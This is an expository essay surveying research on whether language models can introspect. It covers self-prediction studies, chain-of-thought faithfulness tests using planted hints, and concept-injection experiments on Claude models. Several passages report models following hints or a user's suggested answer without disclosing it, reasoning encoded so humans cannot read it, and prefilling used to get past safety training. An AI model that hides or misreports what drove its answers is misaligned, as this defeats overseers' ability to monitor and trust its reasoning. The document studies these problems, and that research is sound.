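| Temperature, judged from the model's own text | Yes | No | No, not internal |
| "I'm risk-seeking", when the same training produced both the trait and the sentence | No | Quite possibly | No, not grounded |
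| "I am thinking about love", completed under stimulation | Yes | Probably | No, not metacognitive |

### When the intervention supplies the answer

The third row of the table comes from a real experimental problem. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risk-seeking decisions, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Although the self-report changed with the state, as it would if it were grounded, the researchers pointed out that it was unclear whether the trait was causing the report or the training data had caused both.

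In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem *causal bypassing* and argue that it is general. An intervention changes the model's state and separately causes the model to report the new state accurately, through a path that does not include the state. This can happen whether the researcher intervenes by training the model, adding a vector to its activations, or putting a cue in its prompt. Shuffling the notes in the marking example would be an instance.

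As a remedy, Morris and Plunkett propose finding an intervention that changes a state and could not plausibly produce an accurate report except through that state. They thought that Lindsey's concept injection experiment qualified. The injected vector might have represented text in capital letters, for example, which has nothing to do with having received an injection. So if the model answered "yes" when asked whether it detected an injected thought, it seemed that the network must have registered the injection. They found it much weaker evidence when the model went on to name the concept, because a vector for capital letters could easily make a model write about capital letters.

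A commenter then suggested how even the "yes" might bypass the state. Suppose you are writing a play, and someone bets you \$1,000 that you can't work the word "aardvark" into it naturally. In one scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether they feel anything. You have the patient answer yes so that they can report seeing an aardvark, though you aren't seeing one yourself. Steering might likewise incline a model to mention a concept, and claiming to have detected an injection would give it a chance to do so.

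Morris and Plunkett amended their post to acknowledge this. According to a reply in the same discussion, Lindsey ran a quick follow-up that prompted the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then bring up a concept just as easily after answering "no", and the results were similar. The commenter considered this decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but still wanted more experiments.

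Morris and Plunkett concede that such judgments rest on intuition about which paths are plausible. An intervention that changed a single state, and affected anything else only through that state, would settle the matter, but nobody has one.

### Which requirement matters for trust

Morris and Plunkett argue that grounding matters most for deciding whether to believe a self-report, because training can teach a model fixed facts about itself, such as "I am risk-seeking", but can't supply one for every situation the model will meet. When a new situation changes the model's state, the fixed fact becomes false, but the model keeps repeating it. A report that depends on the state may change with it. They compare the model to a person who has read that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. That person could correctly guess that they were doing this on some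 occasion without having noticed it, but the guess would be wrong whenever they reasoned differently.

A self-report must be accurate as well as grounded to be useful. A report that matched a state with two possible values 55% of the time would be connected to it but practically worthless. Accuracy only counts, however, if it is measured while somebody varies the state independently of the prompt, as the marking example shows.

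Privileged access affects whether it is worth asking a model about itself. Song and colleagues value introspection because it could let people do without external evaluators, and a model that only reads its own transcript doesn't offer that benefit. But privileged access doesn't guarantee that a self-report is grounded. Suppose training makes a model risk-seeking and also teaches it to describe itself that way. The model can report the trait in one short answer, while an outsider would have to watch it make many decisions to learn the same thing, so the answer could well pass Song and colleagues' test. If later training removed the trait but not the learned self-description, the model would give the same answer and be wrong.

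Internality matters in practice because text can be misleading. An operator may have edited the transcript, or another model may have written the first half of it. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge that any model could continue another's conversation as if it had been the one speaking, which is partly why they limited their tests to single responses.

Trust seems to depend least on metacognitive representation, since a thermometer is trustworthy without representing its reading as its own state. The criterion matters more to people who want to know what kind of mind, if any, a model has. It might also affect how widely an ability generalises, since a network that represents a state as its own could presumably answer more kinds of question about it, but this is a guess.

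### The objection that none of this is introspection

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that the lightweight approach does not identify introspection at all. The targets are Comșa and Shanahan's definition and a related one from the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, who hold that a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Zakharova makes three arguments, each meant to succeed even if the earlier ones fail.

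One argument is that introspection takes time, so it needs a subject who lasts through the process, connected from moment to moment by memories, beliefs and the like. Different machines in different data centres may handle successive steps of one chatbot conversation, and in Zakharova's view only a written record, which the system rereads at each step, connects them. On this argument, a chatbot's talk about its inner life is like a fictional character's diary, which may be full of introspection even though the character doesn't exist.

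The second argument allows that a subject might exist briefly. It starts from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's observation that if you feel hungry in the usual way, you can be wrong about many things, but it makes no sense to wonder whether the hungry person is you or somebody else. A model that judges temperature from a sentence could make the same judgment about a sentence another model wrote, so it does make sense to ask whose temperature is high. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output, which is close to what Song and colleagues did in their second study.

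The last argument is that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection. A smart heating system measures the temperature in each room, adjusts itself and sends updates to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a heating system has no mental states to monitor. Zakharova replies that if the system's readings happened to track a person's mental states closely, on the lightweight account that person could introspect by checking their phone.

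These arguments are somewhat persuasive as claims about the word "introspection", and they matter to anyone hoping to use self-reports as evidence of consciousness. A second version of *Missing the Subject* warns explicitly that it is unclear what we would learn from lightweight introspection about a model's cognitive abilities or any morally relevant states. The arguments matter much less to someone who wants to know whether a self-report is reliable. The heating system's updates are useful because they depend on the temperature of the rooms, and the lack of a subject does not make them less reliable. Of the three arguments, only the one about misidentification is relevant to trust, because a model that can't tell its own output from another's may describe the wrong system.

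The first argument's account of what continuity a model has can also be disputed on the facts. From one token to the next, the network can use its cached keys and values as well as the written record. Whether that is the right sort of continuity for a subject is a separate question.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested privileged access in *Looking Inward* with a prediction contest between models. They asked a model to predict a property of its response to a prompt, and checked the prediction by giving it that prompt in a separate conversation. Asking about a property was meant to make the task harder than simply answering the prompt. One prompt was to name the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. If the model would answer Togo, it should predict that the second character of its answer would be "o". Other questions were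 about whether a number would be even or odd, or whether the model would choose the option that brought in more money. The model had to predict straight away, without writing out any reasoning.

Models were initially bad at predicting their own behaviour, doing about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on six kinds of material not included in the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

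The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Although GPT-4o was the more capable model, Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points. Every other model they tested also predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on that behaviour did. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online post about the study, reports that training the other model on more data did not close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off.

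In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a model that could predict its own behaviour and trained it to respond to some prompts as a different model would. This also changed how it responded to other prompts. They gave it no new training in self-prediction, so if it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should still have described its old behaviour. Instead, its predictions tended to match the new behaviour.

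That result rules out recall, and it is hard to explain by a common cause, because the second round of training contained no descriptions of the model. It fits well with a mechanism Binder and colleagues suggest, called *self-simulation*, in which the network internally computes its response and then computes a property of that response. Training that changes how a model responds would also change the simulated response, so the prediction would change to match without the network using any record or representation of itself.

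Several readers of the post thought this too ordinary to call introspection. One argued that the training may have taught the models to ignore the words "if you were asked" and just answer "what is the second letter of the next country in this list?". If so, the test measures whether a network can do two steps of reasoning before writing anything, as when it names the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". The researchers replied that two capable models can both learn who Clinton's mother was, whereas the outsider model in their experiment could not learn the facts about the other model even after training on them. Another reader pointed out that nobody would call a linear regression introspective, even though one fitted to half of a dataset will match a linear regression fitted to the other half better than a logistic regression will.

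*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) addressed a similar worry with an experiment. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama might predict itself better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is less similar to it. A better comparison would be with a model almost identical to the one being predicted. The study tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

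They measured each model's grammatical preferences in two ways. For a pair such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", the direct measure compares the probabilities that the network gives to the two sentences:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model has privileged access to its own preferences, what model $A$ says when asked should match $A$'s direct preferences better than it matches those of a near-twin $B$. In simplified form, they fitted

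$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A = B]$$

where $r$ is the correlation across sentence pairs, and the last bracket is 1 if $A$ and $B$ are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would show up as a positive $\beta_2$, an advantage for the same model beyond what similarity predicts.

They found no such advantage. On the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models, similarity between two models helped predict how well one's answers matched the other's preferences, but a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than those of a twin with a different random start. The correlations were all weak, at 0.25 or below. The models did well on the grammar questions under both measures, so they evidently understood the questions. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same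 result. It included strings of random words, which have no right continuation that could make all the models agree.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A model that predicts itself by running the question through its own network should also predict a nearly identical model well, because the two would give nearly the same response. Song, Mahowald and Hu's control for similarity would then remove most of the advantage of self-simulation. Binder and colleagues compared self-prediction with prediction by a very different network, so their experiment left that advantage in place. Neither result is much evidence that the models were reading an internal state.

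The studies also differ in that only Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task. Song, Mahowald and Hu accept that larger proprietary models might do better, but they could not test them because their method needs the models' probabilities. Binder and colleagues asked the outsider what "you" would do when the correct answer was what another model would do. They assumed that training would make this mismatch harmless but did not check. They also found that self-prediction failed on longer outputs such as stories and did not carry over to related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

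Later work has not settled the question. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in particular ways), although their performance did not carry over straightforwardly between models or tasks. A model could again answer questions about its policy correctly by working out afresh what it would do. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) credits Lindsey's injection experiments with demonstrating privileged access. Those experiments concern a state present in the network when the model answers. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) takes no position on whether models have privileged access before being trained for it. It proposes a test much like Binder and colleagues' contest, in which researchers would train a different model to predict the first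 one's responses.

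## Do models describe their own reasoning correctly?

People often explain their own choices wrongly. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

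In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt a particular answer later. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs raised the rate of such answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

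### A general theory applied to oneself

Nisbett and Wilson think that people who give such reasons are judging what would plausibly cause a decision like theirs, rather than remembering how they decided. People make this judgement using the same ideas about behaviour that they would apply to anyone else. The knit of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table.

If so, a stranger who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same account. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then estimated how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed what effect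 such details would have.

The readers' and outsiders' answers correlated with each other at 0.77 to 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, where people commonly know what ought to matter, the readers' estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.94 and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations with the true effects were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Even the readers' accurate estimates therefore gave no evidence of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson propose to credit people with awareness of a cause only if they report it more accurately than such outsiders can. Song and colleagues later set a similar requirement for language models.

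These experiments have weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics have also disputed the statistics of the job-application study, and a reanalysis of its data found signs that the readers had some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. For instance, a shopper might be right that the last pair looked sheerer to them without knowing that its position made it look that way.

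*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall et al., 2005) recorded individual people explaining choices they had not made. The experimenter showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure. Raters found the explanations of swapped photographs just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

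The card trick changes the evidence about a choice without changing the choice itself, so it can reveal which of the two an explanation depends on. Some participants cited a feature that only the rejected face had, so their reason came from the card in their hand. Others praised a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so the original choice was still influencing their explanation. People seem to draw on both sources when they report on themselves, without being able to tell how much each contributes.

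### How the network added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 looks like the same sort of mistake. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the sum by building a simplified stand-in for parts of the network, made of components called *features* that often represent something recognisable. The computation ran roughly as follows:

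1. Some features responded to the approximate size of the two numbers, and others to their last digits, 6 and 9.
2. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
3. On the last-digit path, a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9) activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.
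4. The two results together pointed to 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

In the school method, carrying the 1 raises the tens digit from 3 + 5 = 8 to 9. The network did not need to carry, because its estimate already put the sum in the nineties. Its explanation was partly right, since it did use a memorised fact about 6 and 9. The researchers also traced the 95 in the conversation where the model gave its explanation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

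Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the network learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because adding helped it predict numbers, many of which appear in text that doesn't mention a method. For example, the 6-and-9 feature was active when the network predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Nothing in this training required the network's explanation of addition to match how it adds.

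The story about carrying is therefore best understood as a merely descriptive self-model. It describes the method textbooks teach for addition, and the network applies it to itself much as the shoppers applied a general theory of why people like stockings. To confirm this, a researcher would have to change the network's method and ask it again how it adds. The trace is also a hypothesis about the real network. The researchers support it by altering features and observing the output, but they found such traces satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

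### Hints that change the answer

In the addition case, the model answered in one word and explained itself afterwards. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a *chain of thought*. This text is more likely to be informative than a later explanation, because the network can use it while working out the answer.

The usual way to check it is to plant a hint. A researcher gives a model a question, then gives it the same question with a hint such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning acknowledges this:

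$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{answers that changed to match the hint}}$$

If hints change 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those cases, the rate is 40%. The 70 questions where the hint didn't change the answer don't count.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that biasing features in a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* also reports the best-known figures, from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used six kinds of hint on multiple-choice exam questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning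 that left out the hint was usually longer than the reasoning that included it. When further training with rewards made models use hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, some released as recently as early 2026. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used per token barely predicted it.

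These rates are much higher than Chen's, but they don't establish that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge had a looser standard. Young also scored the same cases by searching for keywords and passing unclear ones to a panel of three models, which gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about deference to experts:

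| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

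The professor hint has the highest rate in the keyword search column and the second lowest in the Claude Sonnet 4 column. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor's belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the professor, work through the problem and then present the professor's answer as its own conclusion. Whether that is an honest account of its reasoning depends on what the reader wants to know.

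Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less about the hint than someone who also reads the reasoning. When Young searched the two separately, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, although a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

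The hint doesn't always cause the change in answer, either. A model that is unsure between two options might switch by chance, and the test would then count its reasoning as unfaithful for omitting the hint, even though the omission was correct. *CRoS* (October 2026) still uses planted hints but reduces this risk by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint and by leaving the answers open-ended, so that a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

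Anthropic has written in recent system cards that its newest models follow such hints so rarely that its tests of this kind no longer give meaningful results. The models' behaviour has improved, but with almost no changed answers to count, the tests show little about how fully the models report the influences that do affect them.

### Causes that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for odd behaviour that already occurs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search models' responses to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B said that a short function for generating random numbers had a range of 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs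 from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers applied the method to reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. In some cases, the reasoning misrepresented the cause. Unfaithful reasoning therefore also occurs without artificial hints, though this study doesn't give a rate that could be compared with Young's.

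Looking inside the network did not help to identify these causes. Karvonen and colleagues asked a capable model to predict whether a given edit would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of three tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. The tools' output nearly always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour it led to. But the output of one tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

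The students who remembered the word pairs were in a similar position. They knew they had said "Tide" but didn't connect it to the pairs. Why something happened may be harder to report than what is in mind, for a network as well as a person. A network that could read its own activations might find "max", "min" and the wrong range there, and still have to guess how they were related.

### Causing the answer and reporting its causes

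The planted-hint studies test whether written reasoning reports everything that influenced the answer. This is separate from whether the reasoning helps cause the answer, since a text can do either without the other.

In tests by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matched its internal computation on one problem but not on another. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, though it can't work out that cosine in its head. The user claimed to have done the calculation by hand and got 4. A trace of the model's internal computation showed that it worked backwards from the user's answer. It divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and then multiplied by 5 to get 4. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the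 model calculated the root and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

The written 0.8 was a real step towards the final answer, because the model then multiplied it by 5. But the text omitted where the 0.8 came from. A shopper who truthfully says that the last pair of stockings looked sheerer may likewise be reporting a late step and omitting what produced it.

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning causes its answer by editing the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the text short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. According to Young's summary, the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. Where the edits made no difference, the model had another way to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing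 long after it has settled on an answer. That text might describe the reasons for the answer quite accurately, but the model writes it too late for it to affect the answer.

An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains Turpin's result with a causal diagram. The simplest picture is a chain from question to reasoning to answer. If a biasing feature of the question changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions it, the chain must be missing some influence, but the reasoning may still have affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further and objects to treating an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness, since this assumes that a network's computation could be written out cleanly as a step-by-step story. A short text has to leave out most of a computation spread over thousands of numbers.

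That objection is right about completeness, but it doesn't make the omissions harmless. Readers need to know whether the user's suggestion determined the answer, and a model could state that in one sentence without describing every activation.

### Reasoning that a task requires

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* in reply to the hint studies. The paper suggests treating written reasoning less as a story about what the network did and more as a scratchpad the network uses for tasks that require memory or planning. On this view, developers who want to monitor a model should ask whether the scratchpad contains enough information to do so, which it may even if it doesn't record every influence.

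The structure of a transformer gives this some support, since a long calculation can run out of layers unless the model writes down its intermediate results. The sum 36 + 59 fits within the layers that process one token. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers probably doesn't, so a model that gets the product right without a calculator has most likely used the intermediate results it wrote down. If someone altered a digit in those results, the product should change too.

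When a hint simply names the answer, a model can copy it without writing anything about it. If the hint takes several steps to decode, the model needs to do some of the decoding in its written reasoning, where a reader can see it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* credits Emmons and colleagues and METR with finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, show the same pattern. They follow simple hints without disclosing them but rarely do so when the hint is complicated. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which answers depended more on the written reasoning when problems needed heavier computation and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason. Larger models without that training tended to reach their answers without relying on what they wrote.

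How much this protects a reader depends on which tasks require writing, and that changes as networks get better at working through several steps without writing them down. Training can also make the text less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. After that, unmentioned shortcuts became more common. Young notes work by Roger and Greenblatt in which models encoded reasoning in text that looked like something else, so a model can write down a step that a human can't read.

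Even a calculation that the model needs may omit the reason for doing it. Suppose a model compares two suppliers by working through pages of costs. It has to write down the figures to get the total right, and changing a figure would change its recommendation. But if it chose which costs to include so that the user's favourite supplier would win, every line of the arithmetic could be correct and necessary without showing the reader why that supplier won.

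## Can a model notice a change made to its internal state?

A model can learn about a hint planted in its prompt by reading it. Concept injection instead changes the model's activations without changing the prompt. If a researcher runs the same conversation with and without an injected vector, and the answers differ systematically, the changed activations must have caused the difference.

For a yes-or-no question about the model's state, the size of the effect is

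$$\Delta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{state changed}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{state unchanged})$$

with the text the same in both terms. Nobody can measure this by watching a model in ordinary use, because there the network computes its state from the text. The same text always comes with the same state, so an observer never sees one change without the other.

### Lindsey's procedure

Anthropic first published Lindsey's injection experiments in October 2025. They covered nine Claude models, of which Opus 4.1 was the newest. The main experiment went as follows:

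1. *Make the vectors.* Lindsey used the subtraction recipe from the "bread" example to get vectors for 50 words, such as "dust" and "secrecy". The average to subtract came from a separate list of 100 words.
2. *Explain the setup.* A message told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials.
3. *Ask.* The next message began "Trial 1: Do you detect an injected thought?" and asked what the thought was about.
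4. *Inject.* From just before "Trial 1" to the end of the reply, Lindsey added one vector to the residual stream, at the layer it came from, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 or 8.
5. *Grade.* Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies.

To exclude cases where the model inferred the injection from its own altered output, Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent and the model said it noticed an injected thought before or while correctly naming the concept. Replies failed if the model began with the injected word, or if it denied any injection, mentioned the word and then corrected itself.

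The rule is strict about order but lenient about wording. The grading instructions accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept. Steering alone could complete that sentence, much as stimulation could complete "I am thinking about love".

### About one injection in five

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network, with an injection strength of 2. It did about as well at strength 4. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models (those Anthropic had released) claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

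Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so a 20% detection rate is about ten successes. Choosing the best of many combinations tends to inflate the rate, but is unlikely to explain much of it. In the follow-up that let the model talk about a concept of its choice after answering "no", Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". If a researcher injects a concept on 50 trials out of 100, and the model detects a fifth of the injections and never raises a false alarm, it will answer "yes" ten times and be right each time. Of its 90 denials, 40 will be wrong, so a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

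A vector might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose right answer is "no", such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" and "Are you a human?". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. However, in *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" entirely explained Llama-3.1-8B's apparent detection, although the model could still identify with up to 88% accuracy which of ten sentences had received an injection.

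Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors less readily than concept vectors. It noticed none until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only 9 in 100. At strength 4, it noticed concept vectors with their signs reversed about as often as the originals. The words it named in these cases, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no discernible pattern. Nobody knows what such directions represent in the network, so nobody can tell whether the names are right, but noticing an injection and identifying what it is about may well be separate abilities.

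Post-training seems to matter a great deal to how well models detect injected thoughts. Base models, which have had only pretraining, often claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none, and none of them identified real injections more often than it raised false alarms. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found detection strongest when the model spoke as its post-trained assistant character, with no false positives across diverse prompts.

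Researchers have since found similar behaviour in models that process both images and text. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the main model raised three false alarms in 972 trials, and its success rate peaked at 38% for injections about 60% of the way through the network. When the prompt didn't ask about thoughts, steering alone made the model name the concept in 3.3% of trials. But among the models that followed this prompt, only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and raised no false alarms, yet it named the concept in 3.3% of trials, less often than under steering alone.

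Shiller, who reran a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models, calls the overall results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. The models most likely to have the ability are proprietary, and only their developers can edit their activations, so outsiders can't check Lindsey's main result directly.

### Denials, late detections and "brain damage"

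Opus 4.1 failed four times in five at the best setting and much more often at other settings, and it failed in several ways. At low strengths it usually reported nothing. The faintness of the injection may not fully explain this, because it missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

A more troubling failure occurs when the model denies detecting an injected concept in a reply that visibly shows the concept's influence. With "ocean" injected, one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey notes that some introspective process might still have been at work but hidden by another, such as a learned impulse to refuse. Either way, a reader who trusted the denial would wrongly conclude that nothing had been injected.

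When a thought was injected at later layers, the model sometimes corrected itself partway through its reply. In one case, it denied any injection, described its mental state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then reported amphitheaters as the injected thought. The grading rule excludes this case because the model may have learned about its state by reading its own text.

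At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the model's output, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". After a "dust" injection, the model claimed to see a speck of dust, and after a "vegetables" injection, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Stronger injections often led to garbled text. An injection therefore has to be strong enough for the model to notice but weak enough that it can still answer, and the right strength varies by concept.

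### Telling an injected thought from the text

Lindsey's vectors come from a network processing words, so an injection might just make the model hallucinate that "bread" was in the prompt. To test this, Lindsey showed models an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, and injected an unrelated concept only over that sentence's tokens. The model had to name the word it thought about while reading the sentence in one version of the test, and repeat the sentence exactly in the other.

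For the first version, a judge model picked which of ten words was closest to the tested model's answer, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. A model got credit for a sentence only if it got both versions right. Every model scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 could name the injected concept and still copy the sentence word for word when the injection was moderately strong and applied around two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

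The accurate copying is good evidence that the injection had not overwritten the text. Naming the concept is weaker evidence of introspection, since steering alone could make the model say the word. Removing the instruction "Answer immediately" from the prompt also made the Opus models substantially worse at the task. Lindsey regards the experiment as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is.

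### Disowning a word

In the experiment closest to everyday use, Lindsey did not mention injected thoughts to the model. Many systems let users *prefill* a reply, which means writing part of it for the model, and people sometimes do this to get around safety training. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as the answer, and then asked whether that answer was intended or an accident. Models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

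Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector added over the tokens of the original sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often. In some replies it claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason for thinking of bread. Lindsey also injected an unrelated concept to control for the mere presence of an intervention. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, over the question about whether it was an accident, had no similar effect.

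The effect of the earlier injection suggests that Opus 4.1 answers such a question at least partly from activations cached before the word appeared, not only by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. Lindsey describes these activations as a record of what the model was going to say. The injection worked best at a layer only slightly past the midpoint, and injecting at the layer that worked best in the other two experiments had no effect. A model may therefore use one mechanism to name a concept and another to check whether a word was its own.

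The model's answer became false because it followed the planted state. The model had not chosen "bread" on either occasion. Unlike the photograph experiment, which altered the evidence of a choice but not people's memories, Lindsey altered the network's record and left the transcript alone. Both experiments produced explanations that sounded sincere but were wrong. A report connected to an internal state is only as reliable as that state, so anyone who can edit the activations can change the report.

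### A signal that fades before the answer

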